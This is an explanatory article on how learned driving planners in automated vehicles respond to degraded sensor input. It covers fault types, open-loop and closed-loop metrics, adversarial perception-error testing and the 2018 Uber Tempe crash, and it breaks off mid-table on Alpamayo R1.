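# Keeping learned driving planners reliable when sensor input is degraded

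## What is a perception-to-planning pipeline, and what counts as degraded input?

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus whose computers do some or all of the driving. Its perception-to-planning pipeline is the hardware and software that turns sensor readings into a scene model, the vehicle's internal account of its surroundings, and then turns that scene model into a planned path for the next few seconds. Engineers used to write the planner mostly as explicit rules, but they increasingly use a learned planner, which chooses the path using a model trained on driving data. This model is usually a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts using recorded examples.

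Degraded input means sensor data that are noisy, partly blocked, missing, late or misaligned compared with normal operation. Causes include mud on a lens and a lidar unit that has slipped a degree in its mount. When a planner uses hand-written rules, an engineer can look up what it will do if a reading is missing, but a learned planner contains no such rule, so engineers have to run experiments to find out how it behaves.

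### One moment of driving

A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street, 22 metres behind a delivery van that has just begun to brake. Each type of sensor, or modality, measures something different about the van. The cameras record its shape and brake lights, but software has to use geometry to estimate how far away it is. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses and returns a cloud of points in three dimensions, some of them on the van's rear doors. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast the gap is closing. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe cameras as supplying meaning, lidar as supplying geometry, and radar as supplying range and relative speed, including in bad weather.

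Fusion combines these readings into one scene model. The model can be explicit, with a box for the van (position, size, heading, speed), lines for the lanes and an outline of the free space. It can also be a bird's-eye-view grid, a map from above in which each cell holds numbers that only the later layers of the network use. A prediction step then estimates where other road users will be. For example, it might predict that in three seconds the van will be stationary and a cyclist will still be moving alongside it.

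The planner takes all this together with the route and the ego status, which is the car's own speed, acceleration and steering. It commonly outputs a list of waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at fixed times. NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 planner outputs 64 waypoints spaced 0.1 seconds apart, so each plan covers 6.4 seconds. A controller converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands, the car moves a little, and the cycle repeats with new sensor readings.

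### Three designs

In a modular system, perception, prediction and planning are separate components, and the planner may be a learned model that receives only the finished list of boxes and lanes. Engineers can read that list, test the detector on its own and replace it without changing the rest of the system. But errors accumulate from stage to stage. If the detector misses a van, the planner receives a well-formed list without it. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), adds that later stages can amplify noise from perception.

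An end-to-end planner uses one network to turn sensor data into a path. The network may still produce boxes or lanes as intermediate outputs, but training adjusts all of it to improve the final path, and it can pass along information that boxes would leave out. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) describes end-to-end planners without a language component as having no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning, and Hu and colleagues call them fragile in situations that are rare in the training data.

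Vision-language-action models are a newer kind of end-to-end planner, built around a model that processes images and text together. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced one that robustness researchers have since used as an example. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how it works. The model first turns camera images, recent ego motion and a text prompt into one sequence. It then writes a short explanation of the driving decision and its cause, such as slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking. A second network, the action expert, uses the first one's internal state to turn random noise into a trajectory. Engineers can audit the explanation, but it isn't an independent check on the trajectory because both come from the same images.

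Deployed systems mix these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and numerical features, alongside a slower vision-language model that uses camera data. Dmitri Dolgov, the robotaxi company's co-chief executive, explained the split to Understanding AI in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, using the example of an object emerging from behind a parked car, where milliseconds matter. Waymo (2026) still described the same arrangement in August.

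### Imitation learning, and why there is always an answer

Most learned planners start from imitation learning. The training set consists of pairs: the sensor data $x_i$ from some recorded moment, and the path $a_i$ that a human driver then took. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that its own path $f_\theta(x_i)$ comes close to the human one on average, for instance by minimising

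$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-a_i\rVert^2 .$$

Some developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and is rewarded for those that score well. Both kinds of training shape the network's behaviour on the kinds of input they include. Little of that input is degraded, and the degraded examples are unevenly spread across causes. Possenti and colleagues point out that public datasets of adverse driving conditions mostly cover weather and hardly include hardware, calibration and firmware faults.

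Unless engineers build in a way to abstain, a learned planner outputs a path even when its input is unlike anything in training, and that path has the same format as one based on a clear view. The network applies a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds to arrays of a set size, and a completely black image is a valid array of zeros. The last stage may compute the path's coordinates directly, or it may score a set of candidate paths and pick the highest-scoring one, even when all are bad. Alpamayo's action expert starts from noise and refines it into a trajectory regardless of what the cameras delivered.

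### Sorting degraded input

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults (several causes acting together). Their use of "fault" is broader than that of the functional-safety standard ISO 26262, which defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. A camera in fog still works as built, so fog falls under a sister standard, ISO 21448, which covers the limits of systems that are functioning correctly. For the planner, this distinction matters less than what happens to the data. Most of the experiments involve six causes of degraded input.

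| Cause | Effect on the data | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Fog, rain or snow scatters light and hides distant objects | A stopped car on a country road emerges from fog only 60 m ahead |
| Light | Glare or darkness removes contrast | A low sun directly behind a traffic light washes out its colour |
| Dirt | Mud, ice or water covers part of a lens or window | A lorry throws slush over the left-hand camera just before a lane change |
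| Hardware | A component wears out or breaks | An ageing lidar laser no longer picks up a dark car at its old range |
| Calibration | The assumed position or angle of a sensor is wrong | A knock turns a camera by one degree, which shifts an object 50 m away by about 0.9 m |
| Timing | Readings arrive late or out of step | A frame is 0.2 s old, in which time a car at 50 km/h has moved 2.8 m |

Firmware errors inside a sensor can also delay or corrupt its frames. Causes can combine, so a thin smear on the windscreen may do little harm until the car turns into the sun. They also vary in duration. Glare may end at the next bend, while a failed laser stays out of action until the car reaches a workshop.

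Whatever its cause, damage can be local, like a droplet covering a pedestrian in the image, or global, like the darkness just after a car enters a tunnel. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) damage images artificially, give each pixel a value from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed), and take the average as the severity. A droplet that wipes out 5% of the image and a faint haze that degrades every pixel by 5% therefore both have a severity of 5%. But only the droplet hides the pedestrian, so Tao and colleagues keep the full map of the damage as well as the average.

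Degradation can also affect one sensor or several at once. A plastic bag caught on the lidar housing blocks one wedge of the lidar's view but doesn't affect the cameras, so the car still has good data about that wedge if the fusion step uses it. Heavy snowfall weakens both cameras and lidar, leaving the car to rely on radar.

Finally, the vehicle may or may not detect the problem. If a camera cable is severed, frames stop arriving and a simple timer can detect the failure. Thickening fog wouldn't trigger the timer, because the frames still arrive on time and correctly formatted. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) describes a possible case in which a planner that explains its decisions loses track of the vehicle ahead. Its explanation changes to keeping the lane because the road is clear, and its planned path changes to match, without triggering an alarm.

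Regulators share this worry. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety agency NHTSA to Tesla, concerns nine reduced-visibility crashes of cars running the company's "Full Self-Driving" software. The agency is investigating whether the software failed to detect that glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded its performance, and to warn the driver in time. The defect is so far only alleged.

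### The operational design domain and the driver

How much a missed degradation matters depends on what conditions the manufacturer promised the system could handle and on who is driving. Those conditions are called the operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this as the operating conditions for which a system is specifically designed, including weather, geography, time of day and type of road. A robotaxi service might exclude dense fog from its domain, but this keeps the vehicle from driving through fog only if something on board detects the fog.

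Regulators describe who is driving using the six levels in SAE's engineering standard, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0, the car at most warns or briefly intervenes. Level 1 assists continuously with either steering or speed, and Level 2 with both. At Levels 0 through 2, according to NHTSA, the human drives and monitors. From Level 3 up, the system drives. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the occupants are passengers, but only within a limited service area. Level 5 would work everywhere.

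The legal dividing line is between Levels 2 and 3. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which governs Level 2 systems in many countries, recognises that such a system may fail to detect some environmental conditions and relies on the driver to compensate. Tesla's software is in this category. From Level 3 upwards, no driver is available to compensate, at least not immediately. Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026). When such a vehicle cannot continue safely, it has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over or stopping. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that they require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver.

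### Two kinds of test, two scores

An open-loop test feeds a planner recorded sensor data and compares its planned path with a reference, usually the path the human driver took, without executing the plan. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle drives the plan, normally in a simulator, so each decision changes what the sensors pick up next. If the planner steers 20 cm too far left, the next image is taken from 20 cm too far left, and errors can build up. Open-loop scores can mislead partly because the recorded data always follows the human's path, whatever the planner chose.

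The usual open-loop score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between planned and reference positions:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t-p_t\rVert$$

Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the planned position at step $t$, $p_t$ the reference position and $T$ the number of steps. A plan with three waypoints that miss by 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 m has an ADE of 1.5 m. A plan that runs 1.5 m too far left throughout, possibly into oncoming traffic, has the same ADE as one that only trails the human driver by 1.5 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured an ADE of 2.00 m for Alpamayo R1 on clean images over its 6.4-second horizon, compared with 6.32 m for a baseline that continues straight ahead at constant speed.

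Closed-loop studies mostly report the driving score from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty between 0 and 1, which is calculated in two ways. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the penalty by a factor, such as 0.60 for hitting another vehicle or 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of its route and commits each of these infractions once scores 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of the infractions' coefficients. With coefficients of 0.70 for the collision and 0.40 for the red light, the same drive scores 80 / 2.1 = 38.1.

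CARLA replaced the formula that multiplies penalties because a car could score higher by stopping early. Suppose a car hits one other vehicle in every quarter of the route. Under the old formula, its score is 15 after the first quarter, 18 at the halfway point and only 13 at the finish. Under the newer one, its score rises from about 15 to 26 over the route. Researchers have been slow to adopt the change. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) discusses the flaw and uses a normalised score on its longest routes, while *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) still multiplies penalties. Driving scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the formula and the routes match.

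When input is degraded, the single score can also rate a cautious drive and a dangerous one almost equally. CARLA ends a route once the car has taken no action for 180 simulated seconds, so a car that completes 30% of the route without an infraction and then pulls over in thick fog scores 30. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian and two other cars scores 29 under the newer formula. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) reports route completion and infraction penalty separately, so readers can tell such drives apart.

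## How does a sensing fault become a wrong plan?

A sensing fault changes the plan only if it changes something the planner uses. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, lists such inputs: whether an obstacle exists, where it is and what class it belongs to, lane geometry, traffic lights and signs, the predicted paths of other road users, the vehicle's own position, and the route. Many faults don't change any of these inputs, for example because another sensor still detects the object and fusion keeps it in the scene model.

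The path from a sensing fault to a wrong plan is easiest to trace in a modular system, because it keeps an explicit list of detected objects. An end-to-end planner can make the same mistakes, but engineers have no such list to check for a missing object.

### Missed objects and stopping distance

When the detector misses an object, the planner treats that piece of road as empty. The detector often finds the object later, as the car gets closer, so the practical effect is that braking starts late. The distance a car needs to stop is

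$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay between confirming the object and braking, and $a$ the braking rate. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the car travels 10 m before it brakes and 33.3 m while braking, or 43.3 m in total.

If the car confirms a stationary object at 60 m, it stops with almost 17 m to spare. Suppose a dirty lens delays confirmation by one second, until the object is 40 m away. The car then starts braking with only 30 m left and hits the object at $\sqrt{20^2-2\cdot 6\cdot 30}\approx 6.3$ m/s, or about 23 km/h. A lower speed would shorten both parts of the stopping distance, so a later section covers how fast a vehicle should drive for a given visibility.

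In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each detector error in two public datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. In one recording, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the braking needed to avoid it peaked at 2.4 m/s², far less than in an emergency stop. These results were calculated from recorded drives, and no planner had to react to the errors.

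### Phantom objects

A phantom object is a detection where nothing exists. The planner may brake or swerve to avoid it, which usually just slows the car, although sudden braking can also cause a rear-end collision. Kaul and colleagues describe a phantom that stayed 20 to 25 m ahead of a car for 19 seconds. The car was travelling at about 8 m/s, and the braking needed to avoid the phantom never exceeded 1.6 m/s². But over the whole event, the unnecessary braking added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s, almost all of the car's speed.

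Phantom objects can affect a planner more than missed objects do, even when phantoms are much rarer. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tested PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, at 1,440 recorded moments. It replaced the true list of objects with what a detector would have reported in a low-compute mode and in a full mode. On average, of about 18.5 objects in the image, the low-compute mode kept 5.4 and added 0.83 phantoms, while the full mode kept 7.7 and added 1.68. Detector errors affected the planner's safety loss, a penalty for unsafe plans, at 45 of the 1,440 moments. With the phantoms removed and only the misses left, that number fell to 6.

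This is probably because most of the missed objects were nowhere near the planned path. The researchers also gave every phantom a speed of zero, so one that landed in a moving lane had the same effect as a stopped car.

### Wrong speeds, lost tracks and a shifted position

An object can be in the right place with the wrong speed. Kaul and colleagues give the braking a car needs to avoid running into a slower vehicle ahead as

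$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R-\Delta v\,t)}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $R$ the distance to the vehicle and $t$ the delay. Suppose a car is closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 30 m ahead, with a delay of 0.5 s. It needs to brake at 2 m/s². If the scene model puts the closing speed at 5 m/s, the planner works out that 0.45 m/s² is enough. Because the closing speed enters as a square, halving it cuts the planned braking by more than a factor of four.

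Speed estimates usually depend on tracking, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame. If an object disappears for a few frames, the tracker may lose the link and treat the object as new when it returns, with no history for estimating its movement. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that in highway driving, when the vehicle ahead vanished for more than 0.4 s, the controller treated it as newly detected on its return and braked 0.6 s late on average. The car collided with it in 27.3% of runs. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less frequent, but the distance to the vehicle ahead fell below 1 m in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% under normal perception. At 20 m/s, braking 0.6 s late adds 12 m to the stopping distance, so losing the track can do more harm than the missed detections themselves.

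When a vehicle follows a stored map, an error in its estimated position shifts every mapped lane line at once. According to *SoK*, errors in satellite positioning, inertial sensors or map alignment can all cause this. A car 1.9 m wide has 0.8 m on each side when centred in a 3.5 m lane. If its estimated position is half a metre off to one side, a plan that follows the centre of the mapped lane leaves only 0.3 m on one side. Lidar still measures the distance to a parked car correctly, but on the shifted map that car may appear to be half a metre inside the lane, causing the planner to brake for a car that isn't in the way.

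### Late data

A stale frame adds to the delay in the stopping-distance formula. In the example with confirmation at 40 m, if the data are 0.2 s old, the vehicle travels another 4 m before braking, and the impact speed rises from 6.3 to 9.4 m/s. Moving objects are also no longer where the frame shows them.

Frames can become stale inside the computer as well as at the sensor. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) studied Apollo and Autoware, two widely used driving systems built from separate modules. With ten lidar scans a second, the system drops any scan that takes more than 100 milliseconds to process, and processing time rises with the number of objects detected. The researchers made small changes to the scans to produce extra detections, which raised the average processing time by up to 11.5 milliseconds. This led to a 9% rise in the share of dropped frames and to significant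 errors in the predicted paths of other road users. Noise that creates phantom objects can therefore also delay the detection of real ones. In Apollo, the fusion step waits for the lidar scan, so a slow lidar detector also delays good camera data.

Incorrect timing can do harm even when every image is perfect. If two frames are 0.2 s apart but the software treats them as 0.1 s apart, it calculates twice the true speed for everything it tracks. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) moved released driving models to real vehicles and found one whose memory worked best with a new entry every half second. Writing every camera frame into memory instead lowered the model's vehicle detection score from 0.481 to 0.420 (out of 1) on the same scenes with the same network. Scaling the time stamps to half a second didn't help; the score was then 0.409.

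### How closed-loop driving compounds errors

A car that carries out a slightly wrong plan takes its next readings from a slightly wrong place. Suppose a misaligned camera pushes a car $b$ = 5 cm to the left in every planning cycle, and the planner steers back by a fraction $c$ of the current offset $e$. Then

$$e_{k+1}=(1-c)\,e_k+b$$

and the offset settles at $b/c$. If the planner corrects a quarter of the offset each time, the car ends up 20 cm from the centre of its lane, which is harmless.

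But imitation learning gives the planner few examples of how to recover, because human drivers spend most of their time near the centre. Further out, the camera images differ from those in the training data and the corrections may become weaker. If $c$ drops to 0.05, the same 5 cm push drives the offset towards 1 m, more than the 0.8 m of room in the earlier example. These numbers are only illustrative, but a small, constant sensing error can have a growing effect in this way. The same can happen with speed. A car that brakes late ends up closer to the vehicle ahead than human drivers usually were in the recordings, where the planner has had little training.

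Some indirect evidence comes from NAVSIM v2, a benchmark that tests a planner in two stages. The planner first plans from a real recorded view, then plans again from synthetic views around the place where its first plan ended. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both stages for several end-to-end planners. For LTF, a camera-only planner, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 96.2 in the first stage to 77.7 in the second, and the lane-keeping score fell from 94.2 to 45.4. For DrivoR, a stronger planner, the same scores fell from 98.8 to 90.2 and from 94.0 to 50.1. The sensor data weren't deliberately degraded, so these figures concern unfamiliar states in general. Part of the drop may also come from flaws in the synthetic images or from harder situations.

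Closed-loop driving can also correct errors. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds her in the next, the planner replaces the bad plan before the car has moved far. An error is most likely to compound when it persists or keeps shifting the plan in the same direction.

### EMPERROR: searching for harmful detector errors

Dangerous combinations of detector errors are rare in recorded data, so researchers generate them with a perception error model, which reproduces the mistakes a detector makes. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes such a model as combining the true surroundings with an error term. Engineers then need only the error statistics and don't have to simulate the sensor or the detector. Simple models add noise to each object separately or delete some objects at random, but real errors have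 more structure. For instance, a camera-based detector may report one car twice, at two distances along the same line of sight.

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to reproduce these patterns. Given the true objects and a map of the scene, the network calculates a probability distribution over possible error patterns for each object. Each pattern is represented by a short list of numbers, $z_n$, whose distribution has mean $\mu_n$ and standard deviation $\sigma_n$. A decoder turns a sample of these numbers into the boxes the detector might have reported, in which objects can be misplaced, missing or duplicated. Extra slots let the network produce phantom objects. During training, the network also receives the real detector's output and learns to reconstruct it.

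The researchers then searched for errors that would make a planner crash. Starting from the most likely error pattern, they adjusted the numbers step by step so that the planned path came closer to another object, within a limit:

$$|z_n-\mu_n|\le \kappa\,\sigma_n \quad\text{for every } n$$

With $\kappa=1$, the search stays within one standard deviation of the typical error, while $\kappa=3$ lets it reach rarer errors that are still plausible for that detector.

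The study tested three camera-based detectors (DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR) on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 real driving scenes, each 20 seconds long. The planner was a small neural network that learned by imitation to plan three seconds ahead from bounding boxes, a map, the car's speed and a navigation command. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which its planned path hit another object.

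| Detector | Real output | Most likely errors | Search, κ = 1 | Search, κ = 2 | Search, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 5.09 | 5.88 |
| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 5.27 | 6.20 |
| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 4.77 | 5.35 | 6.28 |

The first two columns of results are close, so EMPERROR is a reasonable stand-in for the real detectors. The search then raised the collision rate by up to 85%, from 3.36% to 6.20% with BEVFormer. It mostly changed the planner's speed, for example by making it brake suddenly or accelerate in stationary traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect this is because a large share of the data is straight-ahead driving.

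The harmful errors were similar in size to DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings, or smaller, which suggests that the pattern of errors matters more than their size. The researchers had also trained a separate version of the planner on each detector's real output, so each version had already encountered that detector's ordinary mistakes. A later section covers planners built to withstand errors sampled from such models.

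The 6.20% comes from a search for the worst plausible case. The search doesn't measure how often that case occurs in traffic, so the figure can't be read as a crash rate. The tests were open-loop, so the car never had a chance to correct a bad plan or make it worse. They covered a single prototype planner, and production planners may be more or less fragile. Because EMPERROR generates boxes, it can't yet test end-to-end planners that pass along network features, a limit that Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge.

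### Wrong traffic lights and signs

A planner can locate every vehicle correctly and still drive through a red light. Zhang and colleagues gave several end-to-end planners the predicted type and 3D position of traffic lights and signs as an additional input. On NAVSIM v2, this raised LTF's overall score from 25.1 to 28.9. They then corrupted the new input by adding noise to the estimated distances, deleting some of the lights and signs, and inserting false ones. The score fell smoothly as the corruption increased but stayed above the original 25.1.

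This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. The camera images reached the planner undamaged, so it still had everything the original LTF had. Glare that hides a traffic light would damage both the images and the extra input.

The researchers tested lane topology, meaning which lanes connect and which light governs which lane, by comparing human annotations with a network's predictions rather than by adding noise. They used nuScenes and VAD, another end-to-end planner. The average path error was 0.62 m and the collision rate 0.16% in both cases. This network's ordinary errors therefore did no measurable harm, but larger errors were not tested.

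In another experiment, they added a simple rule to VAD that stopped the car for any red light within 30 m, and the collision rate over three seconds rose from 0.41% to 0.76%. When the rule applied only to lights governing the car's own lane, the rate was 0.35%. A correctly detected light can therefore still produce a wrong plan if the system gets the topology wrong and assigns the light to the wrong lane.

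Zhang and colleagues also compared day and night driving. The relative error in estimated distances rose from 0.088 by day to 0.160 at night, and the error in the planned position after three seconds rose from 0.88 m to 1.33 m. The distance errors may not explain all of the increase in planning error, because night scenes may be harder to plan for in other ways too.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

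On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system reported no sensor failure during the trip. It was a conventional pipeline with separate stages for detection, path prediction and motion planning, so the crash shows how an error can spread between stages but isn't evidence of a fault in learned planning. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, reconstructs how the software interpreted the pedestrian.

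| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
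| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the object's classification changed, the software predicted a new path without using the object's tracking history. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. For more than four seconds, the scene model contained an object moving steadily towards the SUV's lane, but none of the predicted paths crossed the road.

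The SUV was travelling at about 20 m/s, the speed in the stopping-distance example. Radar first detected the woman when the SUV was roughly 107 m away, more than twice the 43.3 m needed to stop in that example. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m remained. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and at that rate the SUV would have needed about 27 m to stop, even with no delay.

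The software then suppressed braking for another second. Uber's engineers had programmed this delay into any emergency that called for very hard or abrupt braking because they were worried about phantom obstacles. It gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. After that second, the system still couldn't avoid the collision within its limits, and it was designed to respond in that case by sounding an alert and slowing gradually. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (17 m/s). Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s, according to the stopping-distance formula, if the brakes had responded instantly.

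The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking system while Uber's own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

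Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and removed the one-second suppression. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. According to Uber, this version correctly classified the pedestrian at about 88 m and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The sensors had therefore recorded enough data to avoid the crash. The newer version also contained other changes, so the test can't show how much keeping the tracking history alone would have helped.

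## How much worse do learned planners drive on degraded input, and which tests can show it?

Most experiments on this question are open-loop tests on recorded drives with damaged camera images. On average, the damage moves the planned path between a centimetre and half a metre further from the human driver's. These figures are weak evidence that the damage is harmless, because some planners do nearly as well on this kind of test with no images.

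### Planning without cameras

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the end-to-end planner VAD on nuScenes with simulated bad weather, with blank images, and with a false speed reading. The path error in the table is the mean distance from the human driver's path over three seconds, much like an ADE. The detection score runs from 0 to 100.

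| Input to VAD | Path error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 45.5 |
| Simulated fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.78 | 34.3 |
| Simulated rain | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.89 | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 | 0.0 |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 | 45.5 |
| Speed reading × 1.5 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 | 45.5 |

VAD detected nothing when its images were blank, yet its path error rose by only 9 cm. The error rose to 3.19 m when the images were intact but VAD was given half the car's true speed. VAD was relying mostly on ego status, the car's own motion data. This works on nuScenes because 73.9% of the data is straight-ahead driving, and a car doing 10 m/s will usually be about 30 m further along the road in three seconds, whatever the cameras show.

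A small network that received only ego status and a driving command, with no images, had a path error of 0.35 m, slightly lower than that of VAD with working cameras. A version of VAD whose planning module received no ego status had an error of 0.72 m on undamaged images, much higher than that of the blind VAD.

The other columns do show the effect of blank images, which raised the collision rate by almost two-thirds and road-edge crossings by half. Simulated fog and rain slightly lowered the collision rate, but fog is unlikely to have made VAD safer. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 test moments, so a difference of 0.03 percentage points is roughly two plans.

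Planners newer than VAD can still take the same shortcut. *FlowAD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its planner's path error falls from 0.56 m to 0.25 m when the planning module receives ego status (the car's own motion, such as its speed). Such a planner's score on a robustness test may mostly reflect ego status rather than what the cameras see. Running the planner once with blank images would show how much of the score depends on the cameras, but few studies do this.

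### Removing one object at a time

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed single objects, rather than the whole image, from the input to the planning stage of SparseDrive, another end-to-end planner, and measured how much the path changed. They covered 4,016 detected objects in 81 nuScenes frames and used each object's position, speed, type and detection confidence to calculate whether it could physically affect the car.

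Removing an object that could matter, such as a vehicle ahead in the same lane, changed SparseDrive's plan by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an object that could not. The planner therefore responds mostly to relevant objects. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as a typical relevant one. If dirt on a lens makes the detector repeatedly lose and regain an irrelevant roadside object, the planned path could shift even though no human driver would react to that object.

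The researchers then hid the most suspicious objects, between one and two per frame. The path error rose from 0.89 m to 0.96 m and the collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. They conclude that path error can't show what a planner relies on. The blank-image results support that conclusion better than this experiment does, because this one used only 81 frames and didn't show that the new plans were safer. The experiment also didn't damage any sensor. It removed objects cleanly from a finished list, while fog makes many objects uncertain at once.

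### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

If path error is a poor guide, another open-loop score might be better. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from NAVSIM with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan with a set of rules:

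$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the plan avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps enough time to any possible collision, C its comfort, and EP its progress along the route. NC and DAC multiply the other terms, so a plan that causes a crash scores zero even if it is smooth.

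The eight planners with results on both benchmarks ranked similarly by NAVSIM score and driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be identical order). Path error predicted driving score much less accurately in a set of seven planners. UniAD had the lowest path error of the seven, 0.73 m, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 m and the highest driving score, 65.89. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs of values they print give about −0.14. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

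Progress was the part of the NAVSIM score that correlated best with the driving score (0.83). Collision avoidance correlated much less well (0.45), partly because all eight planners avoided nearly all collisions. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. However, the scoring protocol they chose for this comparison moves slow driving into a separate efficiency measure, so the penalties can explain at most part of the drop.

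The correlation of 0.90 is encouraging for choosing between planners, but it is weaker evidence about degraded input because it compares different planners on undamaged data. It doesn't show how much worse a given planner drives in fog. These benchmarks also reward progress most consistently, so they can penalize a cautious planner for slowing down in fog.

### Alpamayo R1 under noise, fog and poor light

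Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran the most detailed test of a recent planner, Alpamayo R1. Both work at NVIDIA, which developed it. They ran the planner on 1,996 recorded scenes, once with clean images and once with each of eight kinds of simulated damage, applied equally to all cameras. The noise levels are the standard deviation of the random change to each pixel, presumably on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

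| Images | What the damage imitates | ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 2.00 |
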